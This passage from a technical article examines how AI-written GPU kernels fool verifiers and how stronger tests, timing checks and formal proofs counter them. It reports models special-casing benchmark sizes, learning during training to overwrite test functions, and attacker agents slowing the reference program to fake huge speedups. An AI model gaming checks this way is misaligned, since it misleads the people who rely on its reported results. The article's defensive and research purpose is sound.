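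| An error in code that the tests never ran | 2 | A slightly wrong constant for another number system | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| A method that suited the measured data | 3 | A sorting step designed for evenly spread values | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement | 2 | A wave simulation already close to the memory limit | 1.26× | 1.00× |

Gallego classifies the first two causes as gaming, the third as overfitting and the last as benign. Gaming here means giving the measured configurations special treatment and neglecting the rest. In the degree-2 example, Opus 4.7 described its fast path as being for "the benchmark case". Overfitting involves no special treatment. The sorting method ran the same way on all data but slowed down when many values fell into the same group.

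The counts make the boundary between gaming and overfitting look clearer than it is. One of the nine tuned kernels had no special branch and looks more like overfitting than gaming. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared subroutine in a way that helped when each thread used it three times and hurt when each thread used it fifteen times. The kernel's speedup was 2.10× on the measured configurations and 0.34× on the held-out one, and the fifteen-use case never appeared in the model's reasoning.

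Only two of the 53 wins gave wrong outputs. The other 14 failures were correct kernels that were slower on the held-out configuration or gained almost nothing there. The 30% failure rate therefore mostly reflects speedups that did not carry over to that configuration.

The other 37 wins carried over, and some were substantial. On one task, kernels kept speedups of 4.8× to 27× with a different number system. But four of the 37 passed with a branch written for the held-out configuration. The instructions for three tasks had accidentally revealed that configuration. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, the branches it had prompted disappeared, and one GPT-5.5 kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. The overall share of kernels that passed didn't change.

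Gallego also tested the intermediate kernels afterwards. In three searches chosen as examples, the measured and held-out speeds rose together until later attempts began building on a specialised kernel. The measured speed then kept rising, while in held-out testing the kernels became slower than the starting kernel or gave incorrect results.

The study had no comparison group of independent attempts, so it can't show how much of this was due to feedback. In an evaluation without feedback, GPT-5.5 wrote the ReLU kernel with a special case for the test size just from reading the task. The study also used a single chip and, in the main experiment, one search per task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 searches, the degree-2 task again ended with a held-out slowdown, though the kernel specialised in a different way. One of the other wins didn't recur.

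A theorem in the same paper limits how far feedback can inflate a score. Suppose the verifier averages each kernel's score over N randomly drawn configurations and returns b bits of feedback in total. With probability at least 1 − β, no kernel's measured average exceeds its true average by more than

B · √(((b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)),

where B is the range of possible scores. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of that range with 95% confidence, 300 kernels written in advance need about 435 configurations, by the standard version of the bound. If the model learns after each attempt only whether it beat the best so far, the same guarantee takes about 10,600. Gallego's searches typically used three configurations and returned full timings, for which the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The bound covers the worst case, and an actual search may inflate its scores far less. But Gallego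 also proves that a search can reach an error of this order by recognising individual configurations, without improving the true score at all.

### Training on the verdicts

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A common method scores a group of the model's attempts at a task and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

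In *Kevin*, Baronio and colleagues scored an accepted kernel at 0.3 plus its speedup and a rejected kernel at 0. Suppose a verifier accepts a copy of the reference program, which has a speedup of 1× and so scores 1.3. If the other 15 attempts in a group of 16 fail, the average is 0.08 and the copy is 1.22 above it. If eight of the others are correct kernels with a 2× speedup and seven fail, the average is 1.23 and the copy is only 0.07 above it. Training therefore reinforces the same exploit strongly on tasks the model can't do and hardly at all on tasks it can. Baronio and colleagues explain the copying they saw in a small model this way. They switched to a stronger model and gave no reward to programs that used PyTorch's own operations.

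One experiment measured how quickly such an exploit can take over. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The scoring program called a function named run_tests, and a deliberate loophole let a solution replace that function with its own. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, 300 independent attempts would have a 24% chance of including at least one such answer. The model discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems passed only its own tests, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. A model trained without the loophole did this about 0% of the time.

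The researchers also tried penalising answers that a detector flagged. A perfect detector kept the share of answers using the exploit near 0%. With a detector simulated at 90% accuracy, the share averaged 15%, because one run learned the exploit anyway. Most runs in the experiment either avoided the exploit or ended with 40% to 60% of answers using it, so an average q over such runs would not describe any of them.

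Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) looked at what determines the speed. The company trained a small Llama model to write short texts and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. For a story about an ancient forest, the results were:

| Rewarded word | Answers containing it before training | Training steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
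| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarity delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. All the starting rates are multiples of 1/640, so they were probably measured on 640 answers, only one of which contained "Tuesday". The starting rates for the rarest words are therefore very uncertain.

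The difficulty of the real task also affected how fast the exploit spread. When the model earned credit only for meeting all of a text's requirements, which it almost never did, the rewarded word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. When only the easiest requirement counted, and the model already met it, this took 47 steps. When the model could earn partial credit on seven requirements, it took 77. These results fit the arithmetic of the copied kernel, since an exploit spreads fastest when real work earns no further reward. But a planted word is an easier exploit than most, because the model can add it and still do the task.

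Stricter rewards may reduce such exploits. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels in Triton, a simpler language than CUDA. Their reward required a kernel to do the main computation itself instead of leaving it to PyTorch. Rules and a language model checked whether it did. They compared their model with AutoTriton, an earlier model trained without such a check. The table gives the share of KernelBench tasks on which at least one of ten attempts counted as correct.

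| Model | Single operations, without the check | Single operations, with the check | Combined operations, without the check | Combined operations, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 only | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| The same, then TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| Imitation of GPT-OSS 120B only | 73% | 64% | 25% | 13% |
| The same, then TritonRL | 78% | 76% | 30% | 23% |

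AutoTriton scores higher than TritonRL without the check and much lower with it. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so the stricter reward may not account for the whole difference. On single operations, the kind of task TritonRL trained on, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between scores with and without the check from 6 points to 3 and from 9 to 2. On combined operations, the gap stayed at 54 points for the model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1. The choice of model to imitate mattered much more there than the stricter reward.

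More attempts can also make the training data worse. In their mathematics study, Rao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make N attempts at each problem, then trained it to prefer an accepted solution to a rejected one.

| Attempts per problem (N) | Training pairs | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 17.9 |
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 ± 0.8 |
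| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 ± 0.5 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 ± 0.3 |

Sixteen attempts gave three times as many training pairs as two attempts did, but the trained model scored a point lower. The extra pairs came from problems where success was rarer, and human raters had found more false positives among solutions to such problems. Rao and colleagues point out a second possible cause of the drop, which would apply even with a perfect verifier. Learning to reliably produce a solution that the model finds only once in N attempts requires a change to the model that grows roughly with log N. The comparison can't separate the two causes. Their own method, which makes two attempts and has the model correct its failures, reached 22.2 with 6,197 pairs.

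Instructions not to cheat are an unreliable defence. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes kernels that returned stored outputs after the first run. It recommends putting rules against such tricks in every agent's prompt, but does not compare results with and without them. In Gallego's study, the instructions for the degree-2 task forbade hard-coding parameter values. The winning kernel read the value at run time, as required, then switched to its special path if the value was 2. Prime Intellect told its model not to write about metals while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The exploit took hold after 41 steps, compared with 64 without the instruction, possibly because the instruction made related words more likely. Larger models may handle such instructions better.

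### How much feedback helps real solutions

Developers use feedback because it improves results. Baronio and colleagues tested this by having each model write 128 kernels per task, either as independent attempts or in chains where the model saw its earlier kernels and their results. For each of 100 tasks, they recorded the speedup of the fastest accepted kernel, or 0× if no kernel was accepted.

| Model | 128 independent attempts | 32 chains of 4 | 16 chains of 8 |
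|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, trained to refine kernels | 0.65×, 76% solved | 1.02×, 83% solved | 1.10×, 82% solved |
| Same base model, trained on single attempts | 0.70×, 73% solved | 0.81×, 79% solved | 0.85×, 82% solved |
| QwQ-32B, the base model | 0.42×, 54% solved | 0.47×, 52% solved | 0.53×, 57% solved |

Longer chains gave faster kernels for all three models. The gain in solved tasks was smaller, only three points for QwQ-32B, so refinement seems to have helped mainly by making working kernels faster. Lange and colleagues found that feeding back summaries of errors produced more correct translations from PyTorch to CUDA than independent sampling with the same compute.

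Both comparisons count what a verifier accepted, so some of the gain could come from false positives. Suppose feedback raises the solve rate from 20% to 40% and q from 0.8% to 1.6%, and the verifier accepts every correct kernel. The false share stays at 3.8%, so first-accepted selection is as reliable as before and needs about half as many attempts. But if false positives always run faster than correct kernels, best-of-k picks one almost twice as often when k is small, despite the higher solve rate.

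Separating the two effects requires an experiment with both independent attempts and attempts that receive feedback, plus hidden tests whose results the model never sees. Baronio and colleagues used both kinds of attempt but had no hidden tests, while Gallego had a held-out configuration but no independent attempts. Researchers could combine the designs by running the hidden tests on every accepted kernel, including those that didn't win, and recording which earlier kernels the model was shown for each attempt. They could then estimate p and q separately for each round and check whether q jumps after the first false positive. Adding a group that received feedback from a stricter verifier would show whether the flaw itself was steering the search.

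Such an experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. In Baronio and colleagues' chains of eight attempts, Kevin produced a winning kernel on 82 tasks. With about 80 winners per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of false winners from 5% to about 19%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with the same probability takes about 430 winners per group. Testing several kernels from the same chain adds less information than testing the same number from different tasks, because kernels in a chain tend to share errors.

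## Stronger tests, independent timing and formal proof

The chance of a false winner in k attempts is at most kq, so cutting q to a tenth allows ten times as many attempts under the same bound. Better tests, better timing and formal proof can all lower q, but each stops different false positives. They also take computing time, and strict checks reject some correct kernels.

### Test inputs a kernel can't anticipate

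A random number generator produces the same test inputs whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the seed never changes, a program can store the expected outputs and return them. The verifier can prevent this with almost no extra work by picking a new seed after the model has submitted its program and keeping it where the program can't read it. It can still record the seed, as the verifier in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* does, so that developers can replay any failure.

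A new seed draws new numbers from the same range, so the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged would pass with any seed, because the task only draws numbers between 0 and 1. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has added a generator to KernelBench that can also draw negative and occasional very large numbers, but users have to switch it on. In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures. Larger inputs expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors, and smaller ones expose errors near zero.

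Some wrong kernels pass all four versions. One task is to multiply each entry of a 32,768 × 32,768 table by a number assigned to its column, then average a function of the results. The model Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that used the row's number instead. Since each number is randomly 1 or −1, about half of the products were wrong, but the average over about a billion random entries hardly changed.

The four multipliers are also fixed, so a model that knew them could write a kernel to suit them. Zhang and colleagues hid the test inputs and sizes from the model on tasks where exploits had survived, and none of those exploits worked afterwards. But hiding the sizes also prevents the model from tuning its kernel to a known size.

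To stop a kernel from passing with answers left over in memory, the verifier can fill free GPU memory with invalid values before it runs the kernel. Any element the kernel doesn't write then fails the comparison. Filling a gigabyte takes about 0.2 milliseconds on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Running the reference in a separate process also keeps the kernel from accessing the reference's answer.

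Tests don't catch every bad memory access. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) found in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that reading past the end of an array in a GPU's fast shared memory returned zeros on three generations of Nvidia chips. The program didn't crash, and Nvidia's memory checker could miss the error. A kernel with this error may give correct outputs on current chips and wrong ones on a future chip.

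### A tolerance based on rounding error

A fixed tolerance can be too wide for one task and too narrow for another. *KernelAudit* sets it separately for each input by running the reference twice, once with 32-bit numbers and once with 64-bit numbers. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding error to expect. A new kernel's output may differ from the 32-bit reference value r by at most

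a + ρ|r|, where a = max(10⁻⁸, 4ε_abs) and ρ = max(10⁻⁵, 4ε_rel).

Here ε_abs and ε_rel are the 99th percentiles of the absolute and relative differences between the two runs. If 4ε_rel exceeds 0.001, *KernelAudit* gives no verdict on correctness.

On the softmax task with rows of 393,216 numbers, a typical correct output is about 0.0000025. Rounding errors are far smaller, so the tolerance is close to its minimum of 0.00000001. A kernel that returns only zeros now fails because its error is about 250 times the tolerance, but it passed easily at KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01.

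The factor of 4 is a judgement, and some correct kernels may exceed the allowance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adding a million numbers in a different order causes an error of about 0.00012, and that a chain of such operations can bring the error to 0.0006. They therefore use a tolerance of 0.001, ten times wider than KernelBench's current one for 32-bit numbers.

Their results also show that a strict tolerance can distort a speed score. Tightening it to 0.0001 cut the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%, but raised the model's average speedup from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average covers only solved tasks, and the stricter check mostly removed slow kernels that add up many numbers.

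### Planted bugs and awkward sizes

*The Correctness Illusion* tests a stricter verifier on 24 small kernels whose correctness is known in advance. Fifteen are correct, and nine contain a planted bug of a kind that language models are known to produce, such as leaving out a square root or a factor of 0.5. The verifier runs each kernel on 30 random inputs in each of two number formats, varies the array sizes, and compares the outputs with a 64-bit calculation on the CPU.

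It rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all fifteen correct ones. With one correct and one faulty attention kernel added, it classified all 26 correctly on each of five types of GPU.

One of the bugs appears only when a row of numbers doesn't fill the last block that the GPU processes and the kernel has to pad the block. Softmax divides e^x for each number x by the sum of e^x over the row. The padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel padded with zeros, and since e⁰ = 1, each padded position added 1 to the sum.

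The kernel was correct on a row of 256 numbers, which needed no padding, but wrong on a row of 3. It failed none of 10 tests with regular sizes, 13 of 30 with random sizes, and 6 of 10 with deliberately awkward sizes. At a failure rate of 13 in 30, five randomly sized tests would miss the bug about 6% of the time, while five tests at a regular size would always miss it.

The paper reports that a typical check, with one input size and a loose tolerance, passed all nine faulty kernels. That check seems to have been looser than KernelBench's, which would catch a GELU kernel that leaves out the factor of 0.5. This mistake doubles the output, giving an error of about 0.35 for an input of 0.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the stricter verifier works than it is that existing benchmarks miss all these bugs.

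The author planted the bugs and makes no claim about how often models produce them. The evidence on false negatives is also limited. The verifier rejected none of the 16 correct kernels, but this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rejection rate of up to 17% for correct kernels.

### The case for fixing the size

Zhang and colleagues vary the values but keep the sizes fixed, because tuning a kernel to one size is a normal way to make it fast. In one task, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that always runs over 64 channels, the number in the test. A fixed count lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in the fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, and a version for any number of channels would lose much of that advantage.

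They add that varied sizes would not have caught the ReLU exploit, which worked only at the exact test size.

The padding bug in softmax is a strong argument for testing more than one size, since changing the input values can't reveal the bug at a size that needs no padding. The right tests depend on how the kernel will be used. If sizes vary, as the length of a text does, accepting a kernel that works at only one size is a false positive. The task can state which sizes a kernel must support, and the verifier can then test awkward sizes within that range and require the kernel to report an error outside it.

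### KernelBench-Verified: fewer false positives and a fairer baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026. Each model made five attempts at every KernelBench task without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. They dropped three tasks whose correct output is always zero.

Besides using hidden tests, KernelBench-Verified changes the baseline by switching on TF32 for the reference. This mode rounds the inputs to 32-bit matrix multiplications slightly and uses the GPU's Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. It can make such multiplications up to eight times as fast. PyTorch normally multiplies these matrices at full precision, but a one-line setting turns TF32 on. A program that uses TF32 through Nvidia's own library therefore looks much faster than default PyTorch, even though it doesn't contain a better kernel.

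With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, and no model was faster than PyTorch on average:

| Model | Average speedup | Tasks with a correct kernel | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 94.3% | 40.5% |
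| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Most of the fall came from the fairer baseline and not from false positives. For GPT-5.5, Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects:

| Tasks | Original method | With one change | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37× | 1.17× (hidden tests) | 0.90× |
| Combined operations | 1.67× | 0.88× (TF32 baseline) | 0.85× |

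On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the hidden tests account for 38% of the fall on single operations and 5% on combined ones. The average weighted by number of tasks is a little under a fifth. These shares would shift somewhat if the changes came in the other order.

False positives were concentrated on simple tasks. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test and failed a hidden one, and 26 of those tasks were single operations. TF32 doesn't affect operations such as ReLU, where skipping work is easiest. A team that optimises such operations therefore faces a higher risk of false positives than the overall average.

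The finding that no model beats PyTorch on average applies to 32-bit numbers. With the 16-bit format BF16, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× PyTorch's speed on combined operations and 1.12× on whole networks. Matrix multiplication takes less time in BF16, so merging the remaining steps saves a larger share of the total time. Zhang and colleagues compared the kernels with PyTorch's default mode, not its compiler, which would have been a harder baseline on many tasks.

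### Library calls and the price of strictness

When a task asks for a new kernel, comparing outputs can't show whether a library computed the result. *KernelAudit* replaces the results of suspicious library calls with random noise and runs the program again. If the final output changes by more than one part in a thousand, it depended on those calls. The audit also compares the GPU programs that run with a list of 23,666 routines from Nvidia's libraries.

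Relying on a library call counts against a kernel only if the task forbids that call. For example, a task may require a new matrix multiplication but allow a library call to add a constant afterwards. A verifier that forbids every library addition would wrongly reject a kernel that does this, and one that allows every library addition would wrongly accept a library call when the task asks for a new addition kernel.

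*KernelAudit* applied its checks to 716 kernels and compared the results with the verdicts of six existing verifiers. The verifiers rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit. Of the kernels that each verifier accepted and the audit could decide, 52% to 67% failed the audit. The collection included specially constructed test cases, so these figures don't estimate the share of accepted kernels that are false positives in an ordinary search.

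Because the audit is strict, it selected a kernel for only 62 of a fixed set of 232 tasks. Of these 62 kernels, 60 were independently labelled clean, one was labelled unsafe, and one had no label. The existing verifiers selected kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, and 15% to 41% of their selections were unsafe.

Even if the verifier that covered the most tasks also had the highest unsafe share, it would have selected about 125 kernels not marked unsafe, twice as many as the audit did. It would also have selected about 85 unsafe ones. The audit is the better choice when an error would have serious consequences and PyTorch can serve as a fallback.

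### Timing the whole computation

A program that shares a process with the verifier can search the verifier's memory or replace its functions. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore runs each submission in a separate process. But a timer for GPU work often has to run alongside the submitted program. *KernelAudit* records which timing functions are in place before it loads the program, then checks for changes. *CANN Bench* states the general rule that the evaluator must control the whole measurement.

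If the timer waits for every stream to finish, the measured time includes work hidden in a second stream. *KernelAudit* also times programs with and without this wait, and withholds its certificate if the wait makes a program at least three times slower. This comparison would miss a program that hides half its work, because the program would take only twice as long with the wait. Always reporting the time with the wait would count that hidden work. The wait adds a small fixed delay, but this hardly matters in the updated KernelBench, where the Stanford lab aimed for single and combined operations to take 1 to 15 milliseconds.

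A verifier can stop a program from returning a stored answer by changing the inputs between timed runs and checking the output of each run. *SOL-ExecBench* copies the inputs afresh and overwrites a 256-megabyte block of memory before every timed run, which clears earlier data from the GPU's cache. These steps make benchmarking take longer, but they aren't included in the measured time. Held-out configurations like Gallego's are still needed to test whether a speedup carries over to other sizes.

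### The fastest physically possible time

Hardware limits provide a check that doesn't depend on the timer. A kernel has to perform a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain amount of data, so its running time is at least

max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

Suppose a kernel has to read 4 GB and write 4 GB on an H200, whose main memory can transfer at most 4.8 TB per second. Moving 8 GB takes at least 8/4,800 of a second, or about 1.7 milliseconds. A claimed time of 1 millisecond must be false, whether the kernel skipped work or the timer missed some of it.

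For other tasks, arithmetic sets the minimum runtime. In the Stanford lab's example, an H100 multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the 137 billion operations take at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so the minimum runtime is 0.138 milliseconds.

This check would have caught the ReLU exploit even without negative inputs. The array holds about 6.4 GB, so a kernel that does the work has to move 12.9 GB, which takes at least 3.8 milliseconds on an H100. PyTorch's version takes 6.97 milliseconds, so such a kernel can be at most about 1.8 times as fast. The false 374× speedup was measured on an H200, but the limit on that chip should be similar because its faster memory also speeds up PyTorch.

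The bound has to reflect the least work the task requires, which can be less than the reference does. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks where a kernel was more than ten times as fast because of a valid algebraic simplification. Small inputs may also stay in the GPU's cache, and then the main-memory limit doesn't apply.

The check takes little compute, but an invalid kernel can pass it by staying above the bound. If the best correct kernel takes 2.8 milliseconds and the bound is 1.7 milliseconds, a kernel that skips a third of the work still passes.

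### Live competitions

The competition platform KernelBot publishes its evaluation code, so participants and their AI agents can study it for flaws. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe the platform's defence system, KernelGuard, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. The system applies expert-written rules to submitted source code and compares claimed times with physical limits. A language model with access to tools looks for new exploits, and its high-confidence findings become simple automatic rules, so the compute-intensive search doesn't have to find the same exploit again.

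Before KernelGuard came into use, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) to three competitions for AMD chips were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. The competitions had no control group, and participants or tasks may have changed over the 32 days. Both counts also omit any exploits that nobody recognised.

A rate of 0.37% is low for a single submission but not for a large search. If every such hack passed the verifier, 300 independent attempts would have a 67% chance of including at least one.

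### How equivalence checking works

Some bugs can escape any practical number of tests. In a data race, two threads use the same memory location without a fixed order and at least one writes to it, so the result can depend on which thread gets there first. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel written by GPT-4.1 that processes four numbers at a time. If the length of the array isn't a multiple of four, several groups of threads write to the same leftover elements. The kernel passed repeated tests, and Nvidia's race checker didn't find the error.

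An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs give the same output for every valid input. It runs each program on symbols instead of numbers and derives a formula for each output. For a softmax over two numbers, a simple kernel gives the first output as

e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)).

A faster kernel first subtracts the larger number, M, to prevent overflow:

e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M)).

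Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so the kernels agree for all x₁ and x₂. For the ReLU exploit, the checker would get x from one program and max(x, 0) from the other. These expressions differ for negative numbers, so the checker would reject the kernel whatever inputs the tests used.

Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, works this way. It also records which memory locations each thread reads and writes between synchronisation points, where threads wait for one another, and reports any conflict. A theorem guarantees that if Volta finds no race or deadlock, every order of execution gives the same formulas. Volta found races in three of seven kernels from a widely cited Nvidia tutorial. Those three relied on a kind of synchronisation that Nvidia later withdrew.

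The method needs fixed array sizes and a reference written as a GPU kernel, which may be wrong. Volta also can't yet handle square roots on symbolic values, so it can't check many normalisation kernels.

### What current systems can prove

ProofWright uses a language model to annotate a kernel with the memory each thread may read or write. The program VerCors then tries to prove that the annotations hold. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares a kernel directly with its PyTorch reference program. It translates the kernel into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and checks it for races. AI agents then divide the kernel into segments and prove that each does its part of the computation, with Lean checking every step.

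| System | What it proves | AI-written kernels proved | Time per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | No illegal memory access or race, and for some kernels the right output | 74 of 100 KernelBench single operations, 14 of them with the right output | About 3 minutes |
| Volta | Same output as a reference kernel, no race or deadlock | One convolution and three matrix multiplications | 42 to 53 seconds |
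| LARK | Same output as the PyTorch program, no race, always finishes | Up to 10 of 12 single operations and 5 of 5 combined ones | 6 to 60 minutes in Lean, plus the agents' own time |

ProofWright's 14 full proofs are for simple kernels in which each thread computes one output. In 17 of ProofWright's 26 failures, VerCors was unstable, and small changes to the code or annotations could determine whether a proof succeeded.

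Volta's longest checks, on attention kernels, took just under three minutes. Zhang, Nie and colleagues point out that Volta's evaluation checked only the first pair of thread blocks, so it covers the whole computation only if all blocks behave alike.

LARK's results depend heavily on the model that writes the proofs. It proved all five combined operations with Claude Opus 5.5 but only one with GLM 5.3. With GLM 5.3, it also proved 10 of the 12 single operations in two programming languages and 9 in the third, at about $73 per successful proof, including the cost of failures. LARK also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used AI software and found a race in the tenth. Most of the adaptations made small changes, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one, so the proofs apply to the adapted versions rather than the originals.

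To test LARK for false positives, the team made one small harmful change at a time to kernels it had already proved. LARK rejected all 42 altered versions. Since it had proved the originals, it was not simply rejecting everything. The test covered only ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication.

### Why repeated attempts can't wear down a proof

If the proof checker works correctly, the false acceptance rate for the proved property is zero. Generating more kernels can't produce one that passes without that property, because a proof covers every input, not just the tested ones. Retrying the proof can't either. LARK's agents may fail many times before they find a proof, but Lean rejects each invalid one, so extra attempts only raise the share of correct kernels that are accepted. If the checker had a bug, more attempts would again raise the risk of a false acceptance, since each one could trigger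 the bug.

LARK's drawback is a high rate of false negatives. It rejected the tenth kernel because of a race that is harmless, since the program discards the affected value. It also rejects kernels that use asynchronous operations, which many of the fastest kernels for recent GPUs rely on. These rejections only mean more attempts under first-accepted selection, but under best-of-k they can exclude the fastest correct kernels.

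The loss of speed may be small when the proof covers only safety. *KernelArmor* (2026) proved memory and thread safety inside an optimisation loop and kept 99% of the average speedup achieved without requiring those proofs. LARK's proved kernels in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, were also fast, running on average 2.6 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's compiler, although the inputs were small.

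### Errors outside the proof

Volta and LARK treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The group-normalisation kernel with the inaccurate variance formula is correct in exact arithmetic, so it would pass a proof of this kind, although it failed when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs. Volta also treats a conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers as no change, so it can't detect a kernel that gains speed by lowering precision. Tests against a 64-bit reference have to catch these errors. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) applies Lean and VerCors to the rounded, floating-point arithmetic that computers use.

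A proof can also succeed when the specification is wrong. In the ProofWright paper, Chatterjee and colleagues print an example that defines ReLU as (x + |x|)/2. The condition given to VerCors omits the brackets, so it reads x + |x|/2 and gives 3 for an input of 2, where ReLU gives 2. The accompanying kernel makes the same mistake, so the two agree. This may only be a misprint, but ProofWright uses a language model to write these conditions, and the team checked them by hand. In LARK, an agent writes the formal version of the PyTorch program, and the team tests that version but doesn't prove it correct.

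The task itself may be flawed. On the three tasks whose correct output is always zero, GPT-5.5 returned zeros and scored speedups of 34× to 235×. Those kernels would pass even if equivalence to the reference had to be proved, because zero is the correct output.

Finally, the proof covers the kernel but not how its speed is measured. The program that launches a proved kernel can still run it in a second stream that the timer ignores, or store the result of one run and return it in the next.

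## Attacking a verifier to harden it and to estimate its error rate

Tests, timing rules and proofs all leave gaps, and the people who wrote a verifier are badly placed to notice them. AI systems can look for these gaps by attacking the verifier. Each successful attack reveals a gap that the developers can repair. A run of failed attacks is evidence that the verifier rarely errs, but it is usually weaker evidence than it seems.

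### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues first surveyed how exploitable existing verifiers are. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work, and didn't show them the verifiers' code. At least one attack succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%, but this total depends on how exploitable tasks are counted. A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same number of successful attacks (3,632) but 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, the first paper reports 13 exploitable tasks out of 89, and the follow-up reports 47.

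To repair such verifiers, Zhong and colleagues built a loop of three AI agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. Before it starts, the solver attempts the unmodified task up to four times, and the team drops any task it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to get a high score without doing the task. It has three tries, and later ones start from a summary of why the earlier ones failed. If all three fail, the loop ends and labels the task "robust".
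2. The fixer receives a record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If it judges that the hacker really solved the task, it can flag that instead.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

The solver is necessary because a fixer that only has to stop attacks can succeed by making the verifier reject every solution, including correct ones.

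Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer, and partly compensated by letting the hacker read the verifier's code during the first eight attack rounds. The verifier computes speedup as the reference's time divided by the new kernel's time, so slowing the reference raises the speedup just as a faster kernel does. On an average-pooling task, the hacker exploited this by finding the reference program in memory and making it do pointless matrix multiplications before each timed call, which produced a recorded speedup of 93,862×. None of the 49 attacks made without access to the code used this approach.

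The second aid was a shared pool of repairs. KernelBench tasks share their checking and timing code, so a repair made for one task usually applies to the rest. Fixers added general repairs to the pool and copied repairs from other tasks into their own verifiers. The final verifier for matrix multiplication contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

### Results on KernelBench and Terminal Bench

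After about a day of hardening on KernelBench's single-operation tasks, Zhong and colleagues tested the verifier for one task, multiplying two square matrices. The attackers were stronger than the model in the loop. In some attacks, they received one of 15 published exploits to copy, and in others they had to find their own. An attack counted as successful if the verifier accepted the kernel with a speedup of at least 12×.

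| Attacker | Exploit | Original verifier | Patched verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Published | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own | 61% | 0% |

Each aid helped on its own. Gemini's success rate with published exploits fell to 6% with the pool alone and to 2% with access to the code alone, but only to 52% with neither.

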